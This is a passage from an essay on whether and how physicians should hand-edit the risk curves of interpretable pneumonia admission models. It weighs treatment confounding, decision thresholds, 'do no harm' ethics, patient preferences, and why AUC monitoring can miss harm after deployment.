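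Training can also split one effect between related features. In *Monotone models*, an online discussion among InterpretML users and developers, Garve trained an EBM on simulated data in which one column was an exact copy of another. The model gave each copy about half of the importance, so deleting one would have removed only about half of the effect. Asthma and wheezing overlap much less than two copies do, so less of the pattern should survive an edit to the asthma curve, but an editor can't tell how much by looking at that curve.

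An effect can also remain in pair terms. Caruana points out that an effect can be divided between a feature's own curve and its pair terms in many ways without changing the predictions. InterpretML therefore has one command for removing a single term and another for removing a feature along with every term that uses it. Its command for forcing a curve to rise leaves pair terms unchanged. *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, in InterpretML's documentation, recommends leaving out a feature's pair terms if the feature has to push risk in one direction for everyone. The pneumonia model has a pair term for age and cancer, so levelling the age curve after 100 doesn't guarantee a level risk for a patient who has cancer.

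A simple check is to compare the average prediction for all recorded patients with asthma before and after the edit, and then with the average for similar patients without asthma. An auditor could also query the whole model, as Liu and Yang did to find planted flaws. But a query that changes only asthma would find nothing wrong, because the edit has already removed the difference that asthma alone makes to the prediction. The auditor would also have to change wheezing and lung disease, in combinations that real patients have.

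### Average risk may be too low

Even setting the asthma term to zero amounts to claiming that patients with asthma have the same risk as average patients whose other features are the same. That average also depends on the care that past patients received.

In the invented hospital described earlier, patients with asthma had a 6% risk of death under past care and a 20% risk if sent home. For other patients, the risks were 11% and 12%. A model with its asthma term deleted would predict about 10% for everyone. If the admission threshold were 15%, the hospital would send everyone home, including the patients with asthma, as it would have without the edit. To get those patients admitted, the editor would have to raise the term to about +0.4.

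Reversing the term would work in that hospital only because of the numbers chosen for it. A term of −0.3 in a real model reflects how much better patients with asthma did than others when both received their usual care. It doesn't measure how much worse patients with asthma would do at home, so +0.3 is no better supported than +0.1 or +0.8.

Edits also affect calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients given a risk of 10% die. In the worked example, deleting the asthma term raises a patient's prediction from 6.9% to 9.1%, although about 6.9% of similar patients in the records may have died. The mismatch is deliberate, because the editor believes the records understate the risk at home. But a mistaken edit would produce the same kind of mismatch, so physicians can't distinguish a good correction from a bad one by checking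 calibration on old records.

Several small edits can add up to a large one. An elderly patient with asthma and lung disease might have three raised terms. If each edit adds 0.2 to the log-odds, a predicted risk of 5% becomes 8.8%. A physician who approves the curves one at a time may consider every change small and never see the total. InterpretML's developers note that forcing a curve to rise can also change the average prediction. By default, their software adjusts the result to keep the average for the training patients where it was.

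### Why Caruana keeps a suspect feature

Developers could instead leave asthma out and retrain the model. One of Wang and colleagues' seven data scientists, who worked with physicians, already removed features whose curves looked wrong. Caruana argues that leaving a feature out doesn't solve the problem. He advises developers to keep a suspect feature during training, see what the model learns from it, and then edit or delete the term.

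If a developer removes a feature from the model, other features can take over its pattern. In an invented example, 10% of patients have asthma, and 60% of them wheeze, compared with 10% of everyone else. Wheezing has no effect of its own, and the asthma term would be −0.3 if asthma were included. About 40% of patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with about 5% of those who don't. If the developer leaves asthma out, the model will therefore learn a wheezing term of roughly −0.1, about a third the size of the asthma term.

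This is worse than a visible asthma term because most patients who wheeze in this example don't have asthma, and the model now lowers their predicted risk too. A physician who sees the small dip for wheezing also has no asthma curve to explain it. If the developer had kept asthma in the model, its term would have absorbed most of the pattern, and the wheezing term would have stayed close to zero. Deleting the asthma term afterwards would then have removed most of the problem.

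The advice is only as reliable as the records of the suspect feature. If half of the patients with asthma have no diagnosis in their records, other features will absorb some of the pattern even when asthma is in the model. Keeping a feature also doesn't guarantee that it absorbs the whole effect when another feature closely resembles it, as Garve's duplicate columns show.

Caruana and colleagues also mention retraining without the *patients* who have asthma. The wheezing curve would come only from people without recorded asthma, so it couldn't pick up the effect of the care asthma patients receive. The model would score a new patient with asthma like an otherwise similar patient without it, as it does after a deletion. But the developer would lose data, and would lose more if they also had to remove patients with lung disease or chest pain.

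### Constraints during training

A developer can also impose a monotonic constraint during training, which allows a curve only to rise or only to fall. Rudin and colleagues note in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that such constraints make a GAM easier to interpret when they reflect prior knowledge, for example that risk increases with age.

Constraining the asthma term would achieve little. If the data favour a negative term and the developer forbids one, training will set the term to zero. It then fits the other features as it would if asthma were left out of the model, and wheezing can take on the negative association instead. In the discussion that Garve started, Caruana describes the extreme case of a feature with an unnoticed copy. The constrained feature's curve looks correct, but the model uses the copy to undo the constraint. Caruana adds that this happens with every learning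 method, though it is easier to see in a readable model.

Some users in the discussion still preferred constraints. Garve felt that changing a curve after training was "hacky", because it alters what the model has learned. Another user worked in a regulated industry and needed every feature to be monotonic, and Caruana agreed that constraints during training were the best option there. In a pneumonia model, not every feature can be monotonic, because the risk of death rises at both high and low body temperatures.

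InterpretML's developers now offer both methods and almost always recommend editing after training. They make exceptions for exploratory work and for cases where a model's developer is certain that the true relationship runs in one direction, as in some physical systems. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a paper from one such field, describes edits to an EBM that predicts lateral spread, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. It limits the edits to features with well-understood physics, whereas the link between asthma and death from pneumonia is less well understood.

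### Putting treatment into the model

All of these methods leave out the treatment that probably produced the pattern. Weld's proposal to add a feature for recent visits to a lung specialist partly addresses this. A more direct approach is to add a feature for intensive care, retrain the model, and then predict each patient's risk with that feature set to "no".

Setting the intensive care feature to "no" for every patient could easily make matters worse. Doctors send their sickest patients to intensive care, so unless the other features capture how ill those patients were, the model will learn that intensive care *raises* the risk of death. The change would then lower everyone's predicted risk, including that of patients with asthma.

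Even with good records of severity, the model needs data on patients with asthma who didn't go to intensive care. If there are none, a GAM will still produce a prediction for them by adding its separate terms for asthma and for no intensive care. That sum assumes that intensive care helps patients with asthma exactly as much as it helps everyone else, which contradicts the doctors' explanation. A pair term for asthma and intensive care could relax this assumption, but only with data on the missing patients. The admission decision also requires data on comparable patients whom doctors sent home.

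Caruana and colleagues say that adding causal analysis to their models would be tremendously useful but difficult. If a hospital has treated similar patients in different ways and recorded why, it can estimate how much the asthma term should change. Otherwise, a developer who models treatment and a physician who redraws the curve both rely on an assumption about how patients with asthma fare at home, but the physician's assumption is easier to find and change.

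## The do-no-harm argument and its limits

The physicians who helped to edit the pneumonia model had no data showing that its predictions for people over 100 were too low. Wang and colleagues report that the physicians feared injuring older people by depriving them of care they needed, which would violate a doctor's primary obligation to do no harm. The researchers of the 1990s had cited the same principle when they rejected neural networks. Nobody on either project set out the reasoning in steps, but as an argument for an edit it seems to run like this:

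1. The model gives a group of patients a low risk.
2. There is no robust evidence that the group is safe without hospital care.
3. Acting on the score would withhold care from people in the group.
4. Wrongly withheld care can kill.
5. Therefore physicians should raise the group's score until evidence arrives.

The conclusion follows only if a physician who lacks evidence should err toward giving too much care rather than too little. "Do no harm" is supposed to justify that preference.

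### The premises, tried on patients over 100

A patient's predicted risk can be low compared with that of similar patients without being low enough to send the patient home. The model's predicted risk falls after age 100 to about that of someone 30 years younger. On the age curve that Caruana and colleagues describe, being 70 adds nothing to a patient's log-odds and being 86 adds about 0.35. If being 101 also adds nothing and every other term is zero, the predicted risk is about the average for the data, roughly 11%. A hospital that admits patients whose risk is above 5% or 8% would admit that patient even if no one edited the model.

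If the edit adds 0.35, then at a threshold of 5% it changes the decision only for patients whose predicted risk was between 3.6% and 5%. Such patients would have to be remarkably well for their age, so the third premise is true of few people over 100, and perhaps none. The premise also depends on what doctors would do without the model. The Pneumonia Severity Index gives men one point for each year of age and women ten points fewer than their age, so everyone over 100 starts with at least 91 points, which is enough for admission.

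The second premise is true of every group in the data. All the patients were inpatients, so the records contain no direct evidence that anyone, even a healthy 25-year-old, is safe at home. Taken alone, this premise would justify raising everybody's score. A physician needs a further reason to distrust one group's score in particular. For asthma, the reason was the doctors' account of how they had treated such patients. For people over 100, the reason is that the model had very few of them to learn from. Caruana and colleagues do mention that the fall in risk could be real, perhaps because of "successful agers", a rare and genetically identifiable class of people whose traits help them survive into old age.

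The fourth premise is also true, but unnecessary admission can kill too. Caruana and colleagues call hospitals dangerous places, particularly for patients with impaired immune systems. If the possibility of a death were reason enough to change the score, the same argument would support lowering it. A physician has to consider how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

An edit meant to last "until evidence arrives" can prevent the hospital from collecting that evidence. If the hospital raises a group's score far enough to admit everyone in it, its records will never show how any of them would have done at home. The edit is then permanent unless someone plans to collect the evidence in another way.

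### Whether withholding a bed is a harm

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, distinguish non-maleficence, which forbids inflicting harm, from beneficence, which requires people to prevent harm, remove it and do good. On a strict reading, a hospital that sends home a patient with pneumonia inflicts no harm. If the patient dies, the infection killed them, and the hospital only failed to prevent the death. "Do no harm" would then be the wrong principle to cite, and the patient's claim to a bed would be a claim to be helped, which a hospital has to weigh against other people's claims.

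Philosophers have long disputed whether allowing harm is less bad than doing it. In 1975, James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but sees the boy slip and hit his head, and lets him drown. Rachels thought the two men equally bad and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. Others reply that the extreme wickedness of both men hides a difference that matters in other cases, such as when saving one person would mean killing another.

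The dispute matters less for a doctor than for a bystander, because the doctor has already taken on the patient's care. Beauchamp and Childress discuss negligence, or falling below the standard of due care, under non-maleficence. A doctor can be negligent by failing to act, and sending home someone who plainly needs oxygen is a harm in this sense.

It also matters what would have happened without the model. If doctors have always admitted patients with asthma and a hospital starts sending them home because of a model, the hospital has taken away a protection they had, which is closer to doing harm than to failing to help. This doesn't apply to a group that doctors have always treated at home, because those patients had no such protection to lose.

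A nurse who puts in a drip that becomes infected has harmed the patient, though unintentionally. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, the harms of needless admission should weigh more than the harms of needless discharge, and "do no harm" becomes a reason to leave people at home. The argument for raising scores therefore works only if withholding care counts as a harm on the same footing as the harms of a hospital stay, in which case physicians have to compare how large the two harms are.

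### Which scores need proof

Under the do-no-harm argument, only low risk scores have to be justified. A group of patients stays in hospital unless someone shows that they would be safe at home.

A recent case supports suspicion of low scores, because a clinician who rejected a model's output as contrary to medical knowledge would have been right. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of bladder cancer recurrence for patients with worse cancer. Its data were better than most hospital records because they came from BOXIT, a prospective trial whose protocol required cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a camera. The model still passed the usual checks. It ranked patients well enough, and its predicted rates matched the actual ones. SHAP explanations did not expose the error because they showed that a feature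 mattered, but not whether it pushed risk in the right direction.

The paper recommends a test that takes an afternoon. Clinicians write down in advance whether certain features should raise or lower the risk, and the developers check whether the model's predictions move that way when those features change. Any score that conflicts with prior knowledge then needs justification, whether it is too low or too high.

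That seems a better rule than suspicion of low scores alone, provided the prior knowledge is good. Worse cancers come back more often, and a model that predicts the opposite is almost certainly wrong. But many doctors were once just as sure that beta blockers were dangerous in heart failure, and a rule that required proof for every low score would have preserved that belief. Doctors' belief that asthma patients are in danger at home is plausible, but the danger is poorly measured, so the belief justifies withholding the model's low score more clearly than it justifies any particular higher score.

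Doctors who distrust only low scores may also never learn that a raised score was too high. When a hospital sends a patient home and the patient dies, the family and the doctors know that something went wrong, and the doctors receive complaints. But when a hospital admits someone who would have recovered at home, the patient recovers in hospital and thanks the doctors, and the unnecessary admission looks like a success.

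### The threshold as a ratio of benefit to harm

Decision theory offers a way to compare the two mistakes. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), apply it to a doctor who isn't sure that a patient has a disease and must choose between withholding treatment, ordering a test and treating at once. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the rule for the simpler case in which no further test is available. It starts from the value of four outcomes, which they call utilities:

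| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | U₁ | U₂ |
| Doctor does not treat | U₃ | U₄ |

If the patient has the disease with probability p, treating has an expected value of pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂, and not treating has an expected value of pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄. The benefit of treating someone who needs it is B = U₁ − U₃. The harm of treating someone who doesn't is H = U₄ − U₂. The two choices are equally good when pB = (1 − p)H, so the doctor should treat when

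p > H / (B + H).

H is the harm of an unnecessary hospital admission, and B is the benefit of a necessary one. Every admission threshold implies a ratio of H to B, whether or not anyone intended it.

| Admission threshold | Implied ratio of B to H |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 3.2% | 30 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 8% | 11.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

A hospital that admits everyone whose risk is above 8% is acting as if the benefit of a needed admission is 11.5 times the harm of a needless one. The 5% line in the Pneumonia Severity Index implies a ratio of 19. When the researchers of the 1990s weighted a death in the low-risk group 30 times as heavily as a needless high-risk label, they in effect chose a threshold of 3.2%.

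*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the threshold "preference". In practice, few people state this preference. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of patients who have had a blood clot. Many guidelines call a 30% chance of another clot within five years high, 15% intermediate and 3% or less low, but it isn't clear how anyone calculated those figures.

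### Why the rule needs the risk if sent home

In the formula, the probability p multiplies B, the difference a bed makes to someone who needs it, so p must describe the patient before the hospital has made that difference. Treatment has already lowered the risk recorded under past care, and the better that care was, the more the recorded risk understates the need for it. If a treatment were so good that nobody who received it died, the records of treated patients would show a risk of zero, and a hospital that put this figure into the formula would refuse the treatment to everyone.

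Even the risk if sent home needs care, because some patients who would die at home would also die in hospital. Djulbegovic and colleagues deal with this by treating the case separately. When a model predicts the very outcome that a treatment is meant to prevent, they replace the threshold for a disease with a threshold for the outcome:

M > H / RRR.

Here M is the risk of the outcome without treatment, and RRR is the relative risk reduction, the share of those outcomes that treatment prevents. H is the harm of treatment, measured on the same scale as the outcome. The rule is equivalent to treating when M × RRR, the absolute fall in risk, is larger than H.

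The invented hospital from earlier shows how much this changes. Suppose the harm of a stay, not counting deaths already in the figures, equals that of a 2% risk of death.

| Invented figures | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if sent home | 20% | 12% |
| Risk in hospital | 6% | 11% |
| Relative risk reduction | 70% | 8.3% |
| Threshold | 2.9% | 24% |
| Decision | Admit | Send home |

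The two groups need very different thresholds because admission helps one much more than the other. A single threshold of 8% on the risk patients would face at home would admit both groups. So a physician who knew the true risk at home, and edited the asthma curve to match it, would still need to know how much admission lowers that risk.

### Caution belongs in one place

The physician who edited the sepsis model preferred false alarms to missed cases. Removing unpredictable dips seemed "deeply safer" to the physician, who thought it would be a catastrophe if a child died because a dip had kept the model from flagging the case. This preference suits sepsis because untreated sepsis can kill a child within hours, while needless treatment usually means some tests and antibiotics.

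Wang and colleagues say they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where they regard false positives as much riskier than false negatives. There they might prioritize lowering predicted risks. A false positive may lead to a biopsy, and screening can also lead to surgery or radiation for a cancer that would never have harmed the patient.

How far the preference reverses depends on which decision the score informs. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. This threshold implies that he considers missing a cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Only a threshold above 50% would imply that a false alarm is worse than a missed case. But men without a dangerous cancer usually far outnumber those with one, so false alarms can do more harm in total even if each does less.

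Both examples depend on the ratio of B to H, which the threshold already takes into account. If an editor also raises a group's predicted risk because a missed case is worse than a false alarm, the hospital counts the same preference twice. Suppose the threshold is 8% and the editor adds 0.5 to a group's log-odds. The hospital then admits anyone in the group whose original prediction was above 5.0%, which raises the implied ratio of benefit to harm from 11.5 to 19 for that group alone.

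Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe the separation of probabilities from utilities as a central aim of medical decision analysis since the 1950s. This separation gives a fairly clear test for an edit. A claim about probability, such as "These patients would die more often at home than the records suggest," is a reason to change the score, while a claim about values, such as "Missing one of these patients would be terrible," is a reason to change the threshold. The physicians' case for people over 100 combines the two. They doubted the low prediction, which bears on the score, and they feared one mistake more than the other, which bears only on the threshold.

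A physician who is unsure of a probability can be cautious without double counting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a group's risk at home is 4% and a 50% chance that it is 16%. The average is 10%, so a hospital with an admission threshold of 8% should admit the group, even though the true risk may be 4%. Uncertainty can therefore justify a higher score, but only if the physician thinks a high true risk is likely enough to raise the average.

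### Harm in hospital and scarce beds

Someone might object that a physician who raises a score only moves the harm to where it is harder to see. Suppose edits lead to 100 more admissions a year, and each stay again does as much harm as a 2% risk of death. Together the stays do as much harm as two deaths, so the edits are worth making only if they prevent more than two. In the invented hospital, 100 admissions would prevent 14 deaths among patients with asthma but only one among the other patients. The objection therefore rules out a general policy of raising doubtful scores, but not an edit for a group that would benefit greatly from admission.

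The harm of needless admission, H, is larger for the very old than for a 40-year-old with asthma, because the very old are the patients most likely to leave hospital less able to wash or dress themselves. Wang's team edited the curves for both asthma and old age, but the physicians explicitly tied "do no harm" to the edit for the very old, the group that needless admission may harm more.

When beds run short, admitting one patient also harms others who need the bed. If a hospital gives its last ten beds to patients whose risk of death would fall by 1 percentage point instead of patients whose risk would fall by 14, it can expect 1.3 more deaths. A physician owes care to the patient in front of them, but someone who edits a model changes the order of the whole queue, so for them "do no harm" can't mean simply protecting whichever group is under discussion.

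Justice takes more than a good overall outcome. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when hospitals use AI to allocate medical resources, procedural fairness requires them to be able to explain the allocation. On this view, people who lose out are entitled to reasons, which favours a readable model. The same entitlement means that a hospital should be able to explain an edit to the patients it moves down the queue as well as to those it moves up.

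The reasons a hospital gives patients for an admission decision have to be the real ones. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, which concerns treatment that doctors think can no longer help, reports that disputes often arise because families don't know whether doctors are withdrawing care because it is futile or to ration it. An admission score can hide the same difference. A patient below the threshold may be safe at home, or may be in danger but less likely to benefit than someone else, and the score alone doesn't show which. If a hospital raises its threshold in a winter crisis, it should say that it is rationing beds rather than tell patients that their risk is low.

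### Edits that only go up

Physicians who check a model for danger tend to look for dips in its risk curves. Wang's team smoothed the jump in the age curve by raising the scores below it, and almost all the sepsis edits raised scores or kept them level on average. Each edit may be reasonable, but a hospital that edits every curve this way will admit more and more people, which goes against the original purpose of the pneumonia project.

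A hospital can keep its total admissions steady by adjusting the threshold after the edits. If it can admit 600 of every 1,000 patients, it can rank them again by their edited scores and admit the top 600. Every patient an edit brings in then displaces someone near the threshold. The editor can look at the displaced patients' records and ask whether they seem safer at home than the patients who took their places. This works only if the hospital accepts that raising some patients' scores will lower other patients' chances of a bed.

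An editor could also look for scores that are too high. Poor past care or chance can inflate a group's recorded risk, and poor care may have done so for patients over 85. "Do no harm" is no reason to leave such errors alone, because an inflated score puts people in hospital who would be better off at home. But the evidence needed to lower a score safely is harder to get, so editors are justified in raising scores somewhat more often than they lower them.

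### Scores that look like measurements

In the previous section's example, reversing the asthma term raised a patient's predicted risk from 6.9% to 11.9%. A doctor who sees 11.9% will probably assume that about 12 in 100 such patients died, but no records support that figure. The doctor may choose stronger treatment because of it or repeat it to the patient's family.

The danger grows when several decisions depend on the same number. Yu and colleagues discuss the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result if the patient was Black. Researchers had added the adjustment to make the equation more accurate, but from 2020 major hospitals challenged it, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force eventually recommended a new equation, refitted without race.

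Doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to decide who may donate a kidney, which drugs are unsafe and how far to reduce a dose. A change to the formula that brings a patient closer to a transplant can therefore lead a doctor to lower the dose of a drug the patient needs. Yu and colleagues report that the choice of formula has large and varying effects on accuracy and clinical outcomes. Editing a pneumonia score carries the same risk if doctors also use the score to choose antibiotics or plan intensive care, because an increase that is right for the admission decision may be wrong for the others.

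Hospitals can reduce this risk by showing the original and edited predictions side by side, with the reason for the difference. The doctor would see a recorded risk of 6.9% and a note that the hospital treats it as 11.9% for admission because patients with asthma received extra care in the past. But a hospital that is willing to show all this may not need to edit the model.

### An open rule instead of an edit

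A hospital could leave the score alone and add a separate rule that patients with asthma are admitted unless a senior doctor agrees that they can go home. This would avoid assigning patients a probability that nobody has measured. The pneumonia guidelines already do something similar by listing reasons to admit patients whom the index classes as low risk. Everyone can read such a rule, and a doctor who disagrees knows what to dispute.

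A simple rule is crude, though, because it treats a 20-year-old with mild asthma and a slight infection like a 70-year-old who was in intensive care last year. An edit is more selective, adding only patients who were already fairly close to the threshold. A separate threshold for patients with asthma combines the advantages of both. Admitting them above a 5% risk and everyone else above 8% selects the same people as adding 0.5 to the log-odds of every patient with asthma, but keeps the displayed risk true to the records.

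The hospital could also rely on doctors to override the score. This respects their judgement about individual patients, but it protects asthma patients as a group only if every doctor remembers, even when busy, that the model is wrong about them. The experiments on biased predictions described earlier give little reason to expect that.

An open rule or a separate threshold seems better than editing the model when a group is being protected out of caution and nobody knows how far off its predicted risk is. An edit is easier to justify when evidence supports a new value, or when many pieces of software use the score automatically and would not apply a separate rule.

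### London's case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London rejects the idea that physicians should prefer models they can read. He argued in 2019 that preferring less accurate models puts patients at risk and, without concrete assurance of some offsetting benefit, is "simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes the phrase and sets out the reasoning behind it, which is that what matters to patients is whether a treatment works, even if doctors don't know how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood.

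London also distrusts explanations as such. *The Deception of Certainty* recounts London's examples of therapies that doctors adopted because of a plausible causal theory and that later turned out not to work. Careful tests are more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) summarizes the practical proposal, which is to evaluate medical AI by the same standards as other medical interventions, preferably in randomized trials, and to accept a black box that passes.

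The unedited asthma term makes the pneumonia model's predictions more accurate, but London doesn't take this as a reason to favour it. London points out that the outcomes of all patients in the model's data depend on treatment, not only those of patients with asthma. The model is correct about who dies under standard care, and hospitals should use it only for decisions it has been tested for. London adds that a model's readability can lead people to treat its associations as causes and to use it for unsuitable purposes.

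That is a serious challenge to the do-no-harm argument. A physician who corrects the asthma curve may believe the model is now fit for deciding admissions, even though all its other curves still describe risk under past care. The edit is also an untested intervention based on a plausible theory, which London warns against.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate model doesn't necessarily improve patients' health, because the result also depends on how doctors respond to it. Experts often reject an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and more readily when they can't see how it works. A less accurate model that doctors understand may therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. But this is a reason to test models in use, and London also asks for trials that measure patients' outcomes.

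Grote credits London for that demand but doubts that the results of AI trials carry over to new settings as well as those of drug trials do. One model detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. A model may perform worse even at a different hospital in the same city. Good average results also don't guarantee a reliable prediction for an individual patient. A readable model gives doctors some chance of noticing when conditions have changed.

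*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* rejects the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because they can fail in ways that a knowledgeable operator can control. A risk model may be more like a radiography machine than like aspirin. The paper accepts that readable models sometimes perform worse and proposes judging case by case whether the loss is acceptable.

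In the pneumonia data, the GA2M was at least as accurate as the other methods it was compared with, so using a readable model meant no loss of accuracy. London's argument is therefore a weak objection to readable models for this task, but a much stronger one to confidence in hand-made edits. None of the replies shows that a physician who can read a curve knows what its new value should be, and reading the curve cannot replace a trial.

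### The patient's claim to be told and to choose

So far B and H have been quantities that a hospital sets for everyone, but patients differ in how much they mind a hospital stay. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for this, RV, which is how bad the patient considers the harms of treatment relative to the outcome it is meant to prevent:

M > RV × H / RRR.

A weight of 1 leaves the threshold unchanged. In the invented hospital, a patient with asthma who dreads hospital three times as much as the average patient, with a weight of 3, would have a threshold of 8.6% instead of 2.9%. The risk at home is 20%, so admission would still be better. A patient without asthma who hardly minds a stay, with a weight of 0.3, would have a threshold of 7.2% instead of 24%. If that patient's risk at home were 12%, they would reasonably prefer to be admitted, but the hospital would deny them admission if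 it used its own values.

Doctors can try to measure such weights with a method called the standard gamble. A person chooses between living in poorer health for certain and taking a gamble that could result in either normal health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference. Yu and colleagues warn that the answers depend on how the question is asked, and that direct measurement takes too long for routine use. They also note that the values of different parties can be fundamentally incompatible. A patient, a doctor and an insurer may accept the same probability and still want different things.

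An ordinary conversation can partly meet this need, if the patient knows what the choice is. Grote worries that putting accuracy first in medicine makes clinicians defer to the model and leaves little room for shared decisions, but doesn't think patients should have to interpret curves or statistical summaries. The clinician or a consent form should tell them in general terms how the model works. If the model has been edited, this explanation should mention the edit. A doctor could say, "The records suggest your risk is fairly low, but people with asthma used to get extra care, so we are being more careful with you."

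In the UK, healthcare organisations also have a statutory duty of candour, which *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes as a duty of openness after a patient comes to harm. A patient who first learns of an edit after being harmed can no longer use the information. If told beforehand, the patient might have asked to stay in hospital, or to go home with a relative and a number to call.

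Being able to follow the calculation may not be what patients care about most. Hatherley and colleagues report that in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, a study of two citizens' juries, participants were less inclined to put explanation above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. Patients may still want to know when a hospital has deliberately changed a score, since the change affects what the score means.

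A competent patient can refuse a bed, but can't have one when none is free. The right to refuse matters for people over 100, because some will want every treatment and others will want to stay at home even if that shortens their lives. Caruana and colleagues mention that doctors sometimes call pneumonia "the old man's best friend", because it can bring a quick death to someone who would otherwise linger for months or years with another illness. Raising the score for everyone over 100 makes the hospital more likely to offer them beds, but a doctor who relies on the score alone may never ask which of them want one.

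## How to find out whether an edit helps patients

Developers usually test a new version of a model on old records, and a correct edit to the asthma term can fail that test. In the invented hospital from earlier, 6% of patients with asthma and 11% of other patients died under past care. If sent home, 20% of patients with asthma and 12% of other patients would die. A model trained on the hospital's records with asthma as its only feature ranks patients with asthma as safer, with an AUC of 0.524. If an editor puts in the true risks at home, the ranking reverses and the AUC on the same records drops to 0.476, which is worse than guessing.

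The hospital could instead deploy the model and measure its AUC on new patients, but that test can also mislead because the model will have influenced their care.

### AUC after a hospital starts using a model

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. They study a simple case in which the treatment, the outcome and the model's single feature are each yes-or-no. In the past, doctors treated everyone or no one. With the model, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this changes treatment for only one of the two groups. The proof also assumes that the mix of patients doesn't change.

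A model can be called harmful if a group of patients has worse outcomes under the policy that uses it than under the earlier policy, and self-fulfilling if its AUC in use is at least as high as it was on data from before its use.

In this simple case, AUC depends on how far apart the two groups' outcomes are. Using the model changes the outcomes of only one group. AUC rises if those outcomes move further in the direction the model predicted and falls if they move the other way. Whether a rise is good for patients depends on which group changed and whether patients want the outcome.

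| Whom doctors treat under the model | Past policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

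The unedited asthma model belongs in the second row of the table, because the outcome is death and the hospital used to admit everyone. At a threshold of 8%, the hospital starts sending patients with asthma home. Their death rate rises from 6% to 20%, from below the other group's rate to well above it, and the AUC falls from 0.524 to 0.461. The table correctly labels this as harm. But if the hospital measures the AUC after 1,000 patients, 14 people who would have lived have already died.

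With a real model, the problem would probably take longer to notice. The pneumonia model has dozens of other features, so it would still rank most patients correctly, and extra deaths in one group would barely change its overall AUC. Counting deaths among patients with asthma would reveal the problem sooner.

The last row is the most worrying. Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate it with radiotherapy for people near the end of life with cancer. A hospital that has treated all such patients wants to spare some of them the side effects. It uses a model based on how fast the tumour is growing, and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who gain nothing from it.

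In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 25 without it. If the hospital withdraws radiotherapy from the second group, 15 more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

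In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found this combination of harm and rising AUC without assuming extreme treatment effects. Something similar could happen with a pneumonia model if a hospital short of intensive care beds reserved them for patients with good predicted survival. If a group had a high recorded death rate because of poor past care, the hospital would give those patients fewer beds, more of them would die, and the model would look more accurate.

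### The same test applied to a correct edit

Monitoring the AUC is no better for identifying a good edit. Suppose the editor enters the true risks patients would face if sent home, and the hospital sets the admission threshold at 15%. The hospital then admits the 100 patients with asthma and sends the other 900 home.

| Invented hospital, 1,000 patients | Deaths | Beds freed | AUC on old records | AUC in use |
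|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, threshold 8% | 119 | 100 | 0.524 | 0.461 |
| Edited model, threshold 15% | 114 | 900 | 0.476 | 0.473 |

A hospital that withdrew every model with a poor AUC would withdraw the edited model, which leads to fewer deaths and far fewer admissions. Its AUC is below 0.5 both before and after the hospital starts using it. The model predicts a 20% risk of death for patients with asthma, the hospital admits them because of that prediction, and then only 6% die.

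The edited model is also harmful by van Amsterdam and colleagues' definition, since 9 more patients die than when the hospital admitted everyone. But the definition counts only the outcome that the model predicts, so it leaves out the infections and other injuries that 900 people avoid by staying at home. If each stay does as much harm as a 2% risk of death, as in the earlier example, avoiding 900 stays prevents as much harm as 18 deaths. That outweighs the 9 extra deaths, so the policy is worth having.

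Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration. It follows from a short equation for each group:

change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment

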